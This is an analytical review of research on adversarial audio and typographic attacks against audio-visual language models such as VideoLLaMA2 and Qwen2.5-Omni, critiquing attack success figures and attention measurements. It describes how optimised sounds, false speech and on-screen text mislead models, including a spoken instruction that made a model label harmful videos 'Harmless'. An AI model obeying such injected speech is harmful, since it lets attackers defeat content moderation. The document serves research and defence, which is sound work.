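Similar studies do include a noise control. Xie and colleagues test white noise with the same duration and signal-to-noise ratio as their attack. Ziv and colleagues, whose attack makes a model act on a chosen command such as "unlock the door", test random noise under the same amplitude limit, and the noise had a 0% success rate. Their control is easy to pass because random noise is very unlikely to produce one exact phrase. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, so noise could succeed far more often and the control matters more.

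The optimisation in *SoundBreak* usually starts from a recording of ringing bells. An obvious control would have been to play that recording over the clips unchanged, at the same energy as the finished perturbation. This would also have dealt with a second problem, which is that a clip with loud bells added does contain bells, so a new answer to some questions about its sound might be correct.

Hiding the soundtrack is unlikely to have cut AVQA accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9% by itself, because most of the questions don't require sound. In *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, Kim and Seo (2025) gave GPT-4o a single frame from the middle of each clip with no audio, and it answered about 76% of the AVQA questions correctly. A video model they trained without audio scored 90.8%. VideoLLaMA2 may depend on sound more than these models do, but the picture clearly contains enough information to answer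 most of the questions that VideoLLaMA2 got wrong under attack.

Loudness alone doesn't make an attack strong either. The answer-likelihood perturbation is the loudest, with 14 times the energy of the original soundtrack, but it flipped only 10.27% of the correct answers on AVQA. I think this is the preprint's best evidence that the strong attacks succeed because of the structure of the added sound.

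The case is much weaker on Music-AVQA. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) tested VideoLLaMA2.1 on 1,800 Music-AVQA questions. Accuracy was 82.1% with the true soundtrack, 80.9% with silence and 77.5% with the soundtrack of another video. An ordinary wrong soundtrack, with no optimisation, thus lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the combined attack trained on AVQA. The two experiments are not identical, since Lin replaced the sound and Hussain and colleagues added to it, but any unrelated sound could produce most of the 13.80% success rate on this set.

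The same control would have been useful for the attention measurements. A loud, unfamiliar sound might increase attention to the audio tokens even without being optimised to do so, and the preprint gives no baseline for this effect.

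## The same attack: what happened to attention

Hussain and colleagues also measured how much attention VideoLLaMA2 gave to the soundtrack and to the picture under each perturbation. They averaged the figures over layers and adjusted them for token count. The table lists these figures from the preprint beside the attack success rates on AVQA, ordered by audio attention.

| Objective | Audio attention | Video attention | Success on AVQA |
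|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean sound) | 9.01 | 15.50 | – |
| Answer likelihood | 9.55 | 14.94 | 10.27% |
| Attention randomised | 10.51 | 14.65 | 17.24% |
| Hidden states | 13.55 | 14.43 | 15.13% |
| Encoder output | 13.55 | 13.96 | 89.12% |
| Video attention suppressed | 14.03 | 13.49 | 18.72% |
| Audio attention amplified | 21.49 | 13.85 | 56.21% |
| Combined | 29.23 | 13.30 | 96.03% |

Under the combined attack, audio attention more than triples, while video attention falls by about a seventh. The rise extends through all 28 layers, with values ranging from 25.96 to 30.34. Hussain and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that forcing a model to attend to corrupted audio is an effective way to attack it. On this view, the attack harms the model both by giving it bad information and by making it rely on that information.

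The table offers some support: across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between audio attention and success is about 0.79, a figure the preprint does not calculate. Loudness doesn't seem to explain the rise in attention, because the answer-likelihood perturbation is by far the loudest of the seven but leaves audio attention almost the same as with clean sound. This partly makes up for the missing noise control, at least for attention.

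But the correlation is not specific to audio. Video attention barely changes, yet its rank correlation with success is just as strong, at −0.82. Two of the seven attacks also include a term that directly raises audio attention. Without those two, the correlation for audio is 0.67, and five attacks are too few to rule out chance.

Hussain and colleagues note that the success rates are sensitive to the random starting point, and the preprint gives only one result per objective. The rates also depend heavily on training. For answer likelihood, one version reached 10.27% and another reached 93.15%, and the table shows only the weaker one. Attention figures for the stronger version would be more informative, because that objective contains no attention term. If audio attention stayed near 9 while nearly every answer failed, that would show that an attack can succeed without a rise in attention.

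### Equal attention, very different damage

The encoder and hidden-state attacks both end with audio attention at 13.55, but one flips 89.12% of the correct answers and the other 15.13%. Video attention differs by less than half a point between them.

The encoder attack's attention ranges match those of the video-suppression attack even more closely. Audio attention ranges from 8.08 to 26.36 across layers under the encoder attack and from 8.57 to 26.47 under the video-suppression attack. The ranges for video attention are also almost the same, yet the encoder attack succeeds almost five times as often.

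The difference more likely comes from the content of the audio vectors, which the encoder objective corrupts directly. Attention may rise as a by-product of that corruption.

Park and colleagues provide evidence that such a by-product is plausible. They fitted a linear formula to predict how much attention each audio token receives from other audio tokens, summed over all layers and heads, using the encoder's vector for that token. In eleven of thirteen audio language models, the predicted and actual rankings of the tokens had an average correlation of at least 0.69. Loudness at each token predicted attention much less well. Since the encoder's output largely determines which audio tokens attract attention, an attack on that output should also disturb attention. But the formula only ranks tokens within a clip, so it does not show that a corrupted encoding raises attention to audio as a whole.

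Video suppression has a different by-product, a 5.02 rise in audio attention. Its objective includes only video attention, which falls by 2.01. Softmax normalisation could explain part of the rise, since attention weights must sum to one and any weight removed from video moves to other tokens.

The order of the tokens helps to explain why video attention hardly falls under any attack. In VideoLLaMA2, all video tokens come before the audio tokens, as Jung, Jang and colleagues (2026) note in *FastAV*, a study of speeding up such models by discarding tokens. Because of the causal mask, the video tokens' attention to one another stays the same whatever the attacker adds to the soundtrack. Only later positions can attend less to the video, but the video figure averages over all positions, including the video tokens.

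The audio figure has a related weakness. Jung and colleagues count 1,496 audio tokens in VideoLLaMA2's input. If the question and its answer options add another fifty, about 97% of the positions that can attend to the audio are themselves audio tokens. A higher average therefore mainly means that audio tokens attend more to one another, and the position that produces the answer contributes almost nothing to the average.

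This also limits the comparison between the encoder and hidden-state attacks. The same average of 13.55 could hide a large difference at the answer position, where more attention to audio might still have mattered. If so, the published averages would also be poor evidence for the attention hypothesis.

### A larger fall in video attention on Qwen2.5-Omni

Hussain and colleagues report the same measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni. Audio attention is 13.01 with clean sound and stays between 12.88 and 13.50 under every attack, with the lowest value under the audio-amplification objective. Video attention falls from 39.04 to between 31.86 and 35.00.

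Hussain and colleagues do not say which perturbations produced these figures. They report training only the answer-likelihood and encoder attacks on the Qwen models, so the other five rows must come from sounds computed on VideoLLaMA2 and played to Qwen2.5-Omni. The rows for those two attacks could come from sounds computed on either VideoLLaMA2 or a Qwen model.

Audio amplification fails to amplify anything here because the sound exploits features of VideoLLaMA2's encoder, and Qwen2.5-Omni has a different one. The different encoder doesn't explain the fall in video attention, which occurs with all seven sounds, whatever their objective. Qwen2.5-Omni may respond this way to any loud sound added to the soundtrack, but there was no noise control to test this. Its token order also gives the sound more opportunity to change video attention, because chunks of video and audio alternate and most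 video tokens can therefore attend to some of the sound before them.

Success rates on Qwen2.5-Omni are available only for the answer-likelihood attack. They are about 5%, whether the sound was computed on VideoLLaMA2 or on Qwen2.5-Omni itself, even though this attack causes the largest fall in video attention on Qwen2.5-Omni, 18%. On VideoLLaMA2, the combined attack lowers video attention by 14% and flips 96% of the correct answers. A fall of this size is therefore not enough to make Qwen2.5-Omni fail.

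### Attacks on early, middle and late layers

Hussain and colleagues also trained versions of three attacks whose objectives covered only some of VideoLLaMA2's 28 layers. The table shows the success rates of these versions on AVQA.

| Objective | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–18 | Layers 19–28 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio attention amplified | 39.75% | 11.98% | 2.04% | 56.21% |
| Video attention suppressed | 2.25% | 27.92% | 2.20% | 18.72% |
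| Hidden states | 32.85% | 2.90% | 2.62% | 15.13% |

Among the subsets of layers, amplifying audio attention works best in the early ones and suppressing video attention works best in the middle ones. Attacking all 28 layers together improves on the subsets only for audio amplification. Video suppression does better on layers 11–18 alone than on all 28, and the hidden-state attack is more than twice as successful on layers 1–10 alone. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless write that success "increases substantially" when the attack covers all layers, and conclude that the subsets have complementary weaknesses.

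One possible reason is that an objective summed over all layers favors changes in whichever layers are easiest to change. Video attention is highest in the first five layers, so it can fall furthest there, but suppressing it in layers 1–10 has almost no effect on the answers. An attack on all layers may therefore waste much of its effort on these early layers.

The table shows which layers the attacker targeted with each objective, but the model's errors may have arisen in other layers. A sound that raises audio attention in layer 5 does so by altering the audio vectors, which also affect every later layer. The preprint gives no attention figures for these versions of the attack, so it is unclear how much attention changed even in the targeted layers.

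The pruning experiment by Jung and colleagues gives a reason for the weak results in the late layers. At the middle layer of VideoLLaMA2, they discarded all but the first ten of the 1,496 audio tokens, then removed a fifth of the remaining tokens at each later layer. The AVQA score rose from 61.4 to 62.3. (These scores are lower than in *SoundBreak* because a GPT model graded free-form answers.) By the middle layer, the model has apparently taken what it needs from most of the audio tokens. The raised attention to audio in layers 15–28 thus goes largely to tokens that the model can do without when the sound is clean. The experiment did not test whether corrupted tokens might still do harm in those layers.

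A more direct test is to change attention and leave the audio unchanged. In *Pay More Attention To Audio*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) multiplied the attention scores from the last position to the audio tokens by 1.1 before the softmax. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni with clean audio on MMAU, a set of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds.

| Layers changed | Accuracy on MMAU |
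|---|---|
| None | 71.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.9% |
| 10–20 | 73.6% |
| 20–28 | 71.4% |
| All | 1.4% |

The early-layer result is perhaps the best outside support for Hussain and colleagues' hypothesis. It shows that changing attention scores can ruin a model's answers even when the audio is intact, in roughly the same layers where audio amplification worked best on VideoLLaMA2. The same change improved answers when made in the middle layers, so extra attention to audio is not always harmful.

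The two failures look different, though. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%, so an accuracy of 0.9% suggests that the model stopped producing usable answers. VideoLLaMA2 under the combined attack still gives fluent wrong answers, with an average confidence of 0.85 compared with 0.93 for clean sound. The intervention also doesn't only increase attention, because multiplying attention scores by 1.1 raises positive scores but lowers negative ones.

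### What the attention figures count

Hussain and colleagues call the figures attention "mass" in the text, which suggests weights, but attention "logits" in the table caption, which suggests raw scores. In both places they describe the figures as normalised by layer and token count.

If the figures are weights, the definition in the appendix means that audio and video together cannot receive more than 28. VideoLLaMA2's language model is Qwen2-7B, which has 28 heads in each layer, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Each head distributes one unit of weight at each position, so the total per layer, averaged over positions, cannot exceed 28. Audio and video together receive 24.51 with clean sound, which is within that limit, but 42.53 under the combined attack, where audio alone exceeds it.

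Dividing by the number of audio tokens instead of the number of reading positions barely changes this. With 1,496 audio tokens followed by fifty text tokens, the maximum for audio would be about 28.9, and only if every later position gave no attention to the picture or the text. The reported average of 29.23 is still higher.

The figures could be percentages of all attention weight, although it is then unclear what the adjustment for token count did. Text would receive whatever audio and video do not:

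| | Audio | Video | Text (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sound | 9.01% | 15.50% | 75.49% |
| Combined attack | 29.23% | 13.30% | 57.47% |
| Change, in percentage points | +20.22 | −2.20 | −18.02 |

On this reading, 89% of the added audio attention came from text rather than video. Text includes the system prompt, whose first token is often an attention sink, so the attack may have mostly moved attention away from a token with little content.

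If the figures are raw scores, they imply a much more extreme shift. A token whose score is *x* higher than another's gets *e*ˣ times as much weight. With clean sound, the average video score is 6.49 higher than the average audio score, which corresponds to about 660 times as much weight per token. Under the combined attack, the average audio score is 15.93 higher than the average video score, which corresponds to more than 8 million times as much. Averages of scores do not convert exactly into average weights, but such a gap would mean that audio received almost all the attention.

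So the same two numbers could mean that video lost a little attention or nearly all of it. A column for text would largely settle which. If the audio, video and text figures added up to the same total in every row, they would be shares of attention weight. Without that column, we can't tell where the added audio attention came from.

Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, use a measure that avoids these problems. For each head, they take the fraction of attention from the last position of the prompt that goes to audio tokens. They then select the 20 heads, out of 1,024, in which this fraction best predicts whether the answer is correct. Heads in which more attention to audio goes with wrong answers count negatively toward the total, whereas the sum used by Hussain and colleagues treats all heads alike.

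They also compare the measure with the model's behaviour by replacing the audio with silence of the same length. They find that the measure is higher on questions where this changes the model's answer. This links the measure to reliance on the audio, though it does not prove that attention causes the answer. Hussain and colleagues make no such comparison.

### Success rates and accuracies that do not fit together

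The preprint also reports accuracy before and after each attack, and for some attacks these figures contradict the success rates. With clean sound, VideoLLaMA2 answers 956 out of every 1,000 AVQA questions correctly. If video suppression makes 18.72% of these answers wrong, 777 correct ones remain. Even if all 44 originally wrong answers became right, accuracy could not exceed 82.1%, but the preprint reports 92.0%.

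| Objective | Accuracy possible given the success rate | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 85.8–90.2% | 85.0% |
| Attention randomised | 79.1–83.5% | 91.0% |
| Hidden states | 81.1–85.5% | 79.5% |
| Encoder output | 10.4–14.8% | 11.0% |
| Video attention suppressed | 77.7–82.1% | 92.0% |
| Audio attention amplified | 41.9–46.3% | 41.0% |
| Combined | 3.8–8.2% | 3.9% |

The reported success rates and accuracies are consistent with each other only for the encoder and combined attacks. The discrepancy is less than two percentage points for three other attacks, but large for video suppression and randomised attention. If the reported accuracies are right, the success rate of video suppression must lie between 3.8% and 8.4%. The success rates come from 2,000 AVQA questions. The accuracies may come from other questions or another training run, but the preprint does not say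 so.

The discrepancy weakens the link between attention and failure. Video suppression produces the third-highest audio attention in the table, but it is the least damaging attack by accuracy. Ranking the attacks by their drop in accuracy weakens the correlation with audio attention from 0.79 to 0.50, and the correlation with video attention from −0.82 to −0.39. The contrast between the encoder and hidden-state attacks remains. Audio attention is equal under both, but the model answers 11.0% of the questions correctly under one and 79.5% under the other.

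### How to separate attention from content

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares an optimised patch with random noise, to show whether optimisation causes the shift in attention. The model tested was OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A patch of random noise in the corner of the image left the model's attention largely stable, but an optimised patch in the same place drew most of the first layer's attention to itself and away from the arm and other relevant objects.

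But such a control cannot show that the shift caused the failure, because the optimised patch also changes what the model reads from that part of the image. An attack on the soundtrack likewise alters both the attention weights and the value vectors that they multiply. To separate them, a researcher has to change one without the other. For the combined attack, that makes four conditions, and the preprint gives the accuracy for two:

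| | Clean soundtrack | Perturbed soundtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights from the clean run | 95.6% | not measured |
| Attention weights from the attacked run | not measured | 3.9% |

The added sound does not change the number of tokens, so a researcher could record all the attention weights in one run and substitute them in the other. If the model answered well with the perturbed soundtrack and the clean run's weights, the shift in attention would be necessary for the attack. If accuracy stayed near 3.9%, the corrupted content alone would be enough to make the model fail. Running the clean soundtrack with the attacked run's weights would show whether the shift alone can also cause failure.

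This is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from a clean run into a corrupted one. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it a standard tool for finding which components cause a behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 objection would apply here too, because the substituted attention weights no longer match the vectors that normally produce them. Researchers would also need to substitute weights from a different clean clip with the same number of tokens, to measure how much damage the mismatch does by itself.

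Another test would be to retrain the encoder perturbation with a penalty for any change in attention to audio. If the new perturbation still flipped close to 89% of the correct answers while audio attention stayed near 9, the original rise in audio attention would be a side effect.

Comparing audio attention on AVQA and Music-AVQA would take even less work, because it needs no new perturbation. The combined sound trained on AVQA seldom succeeds on Music-AVQA, although the model and the added signal are the same. Hussain and colleagues do not report attention separately for the two sets. If audio attention were equally high on both, raised attention could not be sufficient for failure. If it rose only on AVQA, that would support their hypothesis.

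## Misleading speech and on-screen text: attention to the tampered part of a clip

Adding false spoken or on-screen words to a clip can also make a model answer wrongly. Researchers call this a typographic attack because the early versions used printed labels. *QuISE* (2026) traces the idea to 2021, when Goh and colleagues showed that a misleading label could override the content of a picture in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) reports the same weakness in six video models, which consistently lost accuracy when a wrong answer option appeared as text on the frames.

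Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) extended the attack to speech in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*. In some of their clips, the false words cover only a quarter or half of the running time, so they could compare attention to the tampered stretch with attention to the rest. This comparison isn't possible in *SoundBreak*, where the perturbation covers the whole soundtrack.

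### How false speech changes the answers

Chen and Ghadiyaram tested six models. In the main experiments, a synthetic voice repeats a false statement throughout the clip, while the picture is unaltered. The voice names a wrong object on MMA-Bench, a set of everyday videos with separate questions about what is visible and what is audible. It recites a wrong answer option on WorldSense, whose multiple-choice questions draw on both sound and picture.

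They report accuracy and the percentage of answers that match the false statement. They call the second figure the attack success rate, but *SoundBreak* uses that name for a different measure, which counts any correct answer that becomes wrong. "Target rate" is a clearer name. The table gives results for three of the models, in percent.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, false speech | Target rate |
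|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Bench, visual | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 63.8 | 24.3 |
| | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 86.9 | 5.2 |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.6 | 93.2 | 3.8 |
| MMA-Bench, sound | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 46.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 57.4 | 47.4 | 11.9 |
| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 59.9 | 48.8 | 7.1 |
| WorldSense | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.9 | 21.1 | 64.0 |
| | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.7 | 24.9 | 61.4 |
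| | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 59.7 | 36.2 | 48.3 |

The WorldSense target rates are less dramatic when compared with the clean-sound baseline, where about 15% of answers already match the option the attacker would have chosen.

The study tested random noise and random speech, a control that *SoundBreak* lacks. On WorldSense, each changed Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the damage comes from what the voice says. Naming only the letter of a wrong option produced a target rate of 23%, compared with 64% for reciting its content and 82% for a phrase that GPT-4o-mini wrote to steer the model. False speech hardly affected PandaGPT, a 2023 model, on most of the question sets. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition rather than robustness.

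On-screen text affected Qwen2.5-Omni more than speech did. On visual questions, on-screen text reached a target rate of 50%, and text and speech naming the same false object reached 83%. When the two named different objects, the model gave the one in the text in 58% of its answers and the spoken one in 21%. In a content moderation test on a set of harmful YouTube videos, adding a voice that said the video was safe and told Qwen2.5-Omni to return "Harmless" cut the share it flagged from 26% to 8%.

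In a listening test, sixteen people reported an added voice in every rating at the standard volume. At a fortieth of that volume, they reported one in 23% of ratings, and the target rate on WorldSense was only 3.6 points higher than with the voice muted.

### The attack-window share

For the attention analysis, Chen and Ghadiyaram used MMA-Bench and a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that they had fine-tuned to name the sounds in short clips. The false words covered either 25% or 50% of each clip, a stretch they call the attack window. Their measure, the attack-window share, is the fraction of attention that falls inside that stretch:

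$$s=\frac{A_{\text{in}}}{A_{\text{in}}+A_{\text{out}}}$$

Here *A* is the attention from the last position to tokens inside or outside the window, averaged over all heads, all 28 layers and all generation steps. It includes only tokens from the attacked modality, which are audio tokens for false speech and video tokens for printed text.

The measure therefore does not show how attention divides between audio and video. If 6% of the last position's attention goes to audio inside the window and 4% to audio outside it, the share is 60%. The share is also 60% if those figures are 0.6% and 0.4%, even though the model then gives the soundtrack a tenth as much attention.

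A high share also doesn't necessarily mean that the model attended to the false words. The window still contains the original sound under the voice, so attention to a real bark there would also raise the share. For on-screen text, the share covers all the video tokens in the window, including those that show the scene.

Still, where a model attends within a clip can matter even when the total amount of attention does not. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) compares sounds that really occur in a recording with sounds that Audio Flamingo 3, an audio language model, wrongly reports. The model's total attention to audio was similar in both cases, but the attention could concentrate at different moments.

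Chen and Ghadiyaram found that when the attack and the question concerned the same modality, the mean share of attention on the tampered part was clearly higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones. For false speech and questions about sound, it was 57.3% for incorrect answers and 44.7% for correct ones. For printed text and visual questions, it was 43.9% and 34.3%. Much of the difference for speech has another source, so it is not good evidence that the model fails when it attends to the false words.

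### Longer windows produce both larger shares and more errors

A longer window holds more tokens, so if attention were even across the clip, its share of attention would be 50%, compared with 25% for the short window. Longer false speech also causes more errors. The model got 66% of the sound questions wrong with the short window and 83% with the long one. Wrong answers therefore come more often from clips with the long window, which would have a higher share even if attention were even.

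This alone can produce a gap between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the attention share were always 40% in short windows and 65% in long ones, whether the answer was right or wrong. With the study's actual numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the pooled averages would be 48.4% for correct answers and 53.9% for incorrect ones. The averages would differ by 5.5 points even though attention had no relation to correctness at either length.

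Chen and Ghadiyaram therefore also report the two lengths separately:

| Attack and question | Window | Correct / incorrect answers | Share, correct | Share, incorrect | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, sound | 25% | 448 / 852 | 39.04% | 41.20% | 2.16 |
| Speech, sound | 50% | 227 / 1,074 | 60.59% | 67.63% | 7.04 |
| Text, visual | 25% | 930 / 208 | 26.74% | 34.49% | 7.76 |
| Text, visual | 50% | 880 / 258 | 44.25% | 52.51% | 8.26 |

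These rows are not directly comparable with the pooled means, which come from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for each pairing. The table uses every example, 2,601 for speech and 2,276 for text. Pooling the table's own speech figures gives a fairer comparison, with averages of 46.3% and 55.9%, a gap of 9.7 points instead of the 12.6 in the smaller sample. Giving the two window lengths equal weight reduces the gap to 4.6 points, so window length accounts for about half of the 9.7-point gap.

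For printed text, the same calculation lowers the gap only from 9.2 points to 8.0. The error rate for text rises little with window length, from 18% to 23%, so length can distort the comparison less. The evidence that wrong answers are associated with more attention to the window is therefore much stronger for text than for speech.

The model can attend to the false speech and still answer correctly. When it answered correctly, the short speech window still received 39% of the audio attention, though it took up only 25% of the running time. Chen and Ghadiyaram found a similar effect in the original model's answer scores. At each layer, they converted the vector at the last position into a score for every option and checked whether false speech raised the score of the attacker's option more than those of the other wrong options. At layer 25, it did so for 105 of 113 WorldSense questions. It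 did so for 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the attack.

### Why the link remains a correlation

Clips with windows of equal length still differ in other ways. For example, faint original sound may draw more attention to the added voice and also make the question harder. The share of attention and the errors would then rise together without either causing the other.

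When false speech accompanied a question about the visuals, or on-screen text accompanied a question about the sound, the attack-window share differed little between correct and incorrect answers, or differed in the opposite direction. Yet false speech lowered the original model's accuracy on visual questions by nearly 13 points. The attack-window share doesn't detect what causes these errors. One possibility is a shift of attention from video to audio as a whole, which it cannot measure.

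A classifier trained to predict correctness from attention showed the same pattern. On answer classes it had not seen in training, it was right 74.7% of the time for speech with sound questions, compared with 61.6% for a classifier trained on shuffled labels. For text with visual questions, the figures were 71.6% and 61.8%, and for the other two pairings the gain was about one percentage point. But shuffling the labels also breaks the link between window length and errors, so this control doesn't rule out that the classifier was partly detecting length. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, guessing "correct" for every short window and "wrong" for every long one would be right about 61% of the time for speech and 53% for text.

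Adding a hint to the question avoids this problem because the clip and its window stay the same. Chen and Ghadiyaram warned the model to ignore misleading speech or on-screen text. With the warning, the answers to sixteen sound questions changed from wrong to right, and the share of attention on the window fell by an average of 5.0 points in those cases. The answers to twenty visual questions also changed from wrong to right, and the share fell by 10.9 points. In each setting, three answers changed from right to wrong, and the share rose. Three other hints produced changes in the same direction for text but mixed results for speech. These groups are small, and a warning could lower attention to the window and improve the answer through separate mechanisms.

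In the most informative test, Chen and Ghadiyaram placed the same false recorded sentence early, in the middle or late in each of 100 clips and gave the clips to the original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They measured attention from the last position of the prompt in layers 20, 24 and 27.

| Added sentence | Share: early / middle / late | Accuracy: early / middle / late |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong sound | 42.8% / 43.9% / 50.6% | 23% / 23% / 23% |
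| "This is an audio recording." | 32.3% / 33.5% / 38.6% | 48% / 51% / 49% |

Accuracy was 55% without added speech. Moving the misleading sentence from early to late raised its share of attention by 7.8 points but didn't change accuracy. That rise is larger than both speech gaps found within windows of equal length (2.16 and 7.04 points). The layers and model version differ from the earlier analysis, and a small effect could go undetected in 100 clips, but a rise of this size is evidently not enough to cause more errors. The misleading sentence received 10 to 12 points more attention than the harmless one, but the two differ in length as well as meaning, so window length may again explain part of the gap.

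Showing that an attack works through attention requires changing the attention. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this in CLIP's image encoder by switching off the heads that pass information about written words to the position summarising the image. Accuracy rose by up to 22% on images with misleading labels and fell by less than 1% on ordinary images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting attention inside the vision encoders of larger vision-language models also improves their answers under such attacks. Some of the damage from printed text may therefore occur before the language model receives the video tokens, and the attack-window share would not measure that damage.

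### Difference maps from a single recording

Another way to look for a shift is to subtract one whole attention pattern from another. Zhang, Mi and colleagues did this for Qwen2-Audio in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (November 2026). Their attack uses an optimised perturbation that pushes the output of several speech encoders away from what they produce for clean speech. On one set of English recordings, it raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 3% to 97%.

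For a layer *l*, the difference map is

$$\Delta A_l=A_l^{\text{attacked}}-A_l^{\text{clean}},\qquad \sum_j \Delta A_{l,ij}=0$$

where *A* is the matrix of attention weights averaged over heads. Each cell shows how much the attention from position *i* to position *j* changed. The second equation holds because each position's weights sum to 1 in both runs, so any change at all produces both increases and decreases. To find a shift from audio to text, a researcher would have to add up the cells for all audio positions and see whether the total is negative.

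Zhang and colleagues found larger changes in the middle and upper layers, concentrated near the edges of the audio, the start of the target text and a few other positions. Hussain and colleagues reported a rise in audio attention that was uniform across layers, but their figure is a total for all audio tokens. Individual cells can change a lot while the total stays the same.

The maps come from one recording and its attacked version. They can show that the attack rearranged attention in that case, and they can help identify layers and positions to measure in a larger sample. They can't establish Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that attacked audio weakens the model's reliance on the audio context and moves attention towards the text, because they cover only one recording and attention weights don't measure reliance.

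The difference between layers may also arise because small changes in the input can grow as a network processes them. In HuBERT, a speech encoder, Zhang and colleagues found that the similarity between clean and attacked vectors fell from 0.881 at the input to 0.079 at the final layer. If the vectors in Qwen2-Audio's language model diverge in the same way, its attention weights will also differ more in later layers, even if attention plays no special part in the failure. An attention map for ordinary noise would help to distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues found that noise of equal energy did little harm to recognition, but they did not measure its effect on attention.

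Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, use paired differences, a design better suited to general claims. They ask four vision-language models 2,000 questions, each with an image and either a truthful or a false document. The two versions of a prompt differ only in the claimed answer, which largely removes prompt length as a confounder. For each pair and each layer, they compare the image's share of attention at the last position, then test whether a low share predicts that the model will repeat the document's claim. They treat any such link as only a correlation, on the grounds that attention weights are not explanations.

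## Captioning clips with swapped soundtracks: audio that is encoded but not reported

A model may leave a sound out of a caption because it never recognised the sound, or because it recognised it but wrote about something else. Attention weights cannot distinguish these cases. In a study posted in April 2026, mainly on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Selvakumar and colleagues therefore also decoded what the vectors at the audio positions contain and used attention knockout to test whether the captions depended on those positions. They also compared the model with a similar one that takes no audio, to find the source of its preference for the picture.

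### The clips and the scoring

Half of the 500 AudioCaps clips in the test set keep their own soundtrack (matched clips), and half have a soundtrack from another video (conflict clips). To make the conflict clips, Selvakumar and colleagues compared written descriptions of the sounds and pictures, paired each video with a soundtrack whose description was very different, and kept the 250 least similar pairs. One conflict clip shows a bird on a wire with its beak open, while the soundtrack has a man talking over running water and tapping.

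The researchers built their own test set because the picture in existing tests was often not misleading enough. In one category of AVHBench, for example, a set of questions designed to make models report sounds that the picture only suggests, accuracy was 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it.

A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares each caption with a reference description and gives it separate scores from 0 to 1 for sound and picture. The sound score ignores visual details but drops when the caption mentions sounds that are not there. In one example given to Qwen3-32B, a score of 0.25 goes to a caption that mentions a drill but misses the music and speech and adds birdsong, rustling and a sigh.

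Two graduate students scored 200 of the captions in the same way. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for picture. The judge therefore ranks captions much as people do, but a score of 23% does not mean the caption reports 23% of the sounds.

With the prompt "describe what you see and hear", Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 60% for sound on matched clips and 23% on conflict clips. Part of the drop may come from sounds the model adds to the caption based on the video alone. If a dog is visible and the caption mentions barking, it gains marks on a matched clip but loses them on a conflict clip.

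The model sometimes mentions the sound that is actually playing. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, asked the same model for one sentence about "the scene and its sounds together", and 28 of its 50 captions for swapped clips mentioned the event in the soundtrack.

Newer models fail a related test, in which they must judge whether the sound fits the picture. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 93.6% of clips correctly when they had their own soundtrack and 18.3% when the soundtrack was swapped. Qwen3-Omni scored 75.4% and 37.3%. A model could fail this test and still describe the sound correctly, so these scores are not comparable with those for captions.

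### Attention to audio fades after the early layers

Selvakumar and colleagues computed the attention curves by averaging the attention from all the words in a caption to the audio, the video and the text of the question. Audio gets 40–50% of the attention in layers 0–5 and almost nothing afterwards. Video's share rises through the middle of the network and reaches 20–40% in layers 15–30. The question has the fewest tokens but gets 60–100% throughout. These ranges must be approximate, because audio can't get more than 40% where the question gets at least 60%.

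Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers largely ignore audio. But their attention curves combine matched and conflict clips, so they show how the model divides its attention when writing captions in general, not whether that changes when the sound doesn't match the picture.

They also average over all the words in each caption. Most of a typical caption describes the scene, and words such as "grass" or "the" depend little on the soundtrack. Suppose that in a 40-word caption, the two words that name a sound each give 30% of their attention to audio in some late layer, and the other 38 give it none. The average is then 1.5%, which would barely show on the curve.

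### Decoding the audio positions

Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens to find out whether the model had recognised the sounds. This method computes output logits from the vectors of earlier layers as well as the last, and here it gives the highest-scoring word at each audio position.

Many of these words described the soundtrack. Sound sources such as "drill", "engine" and "horse" appeared most consistently, actions such as "typing" less so, and qualities such as "light music" rarely. Some words were in Chinese, probably because Qwen's training data contains a lot of Chinese text. The judge then estimated how many of the sounds in the reference description were covered by the decoded words.

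| Model | Sounds covered by decoded words | Audio score of conflict-clip captions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The first column measures recall by counting the sounds found, while the second also penalises invented sounds. The gap between them therefore does not measure how much audio information the model loses.

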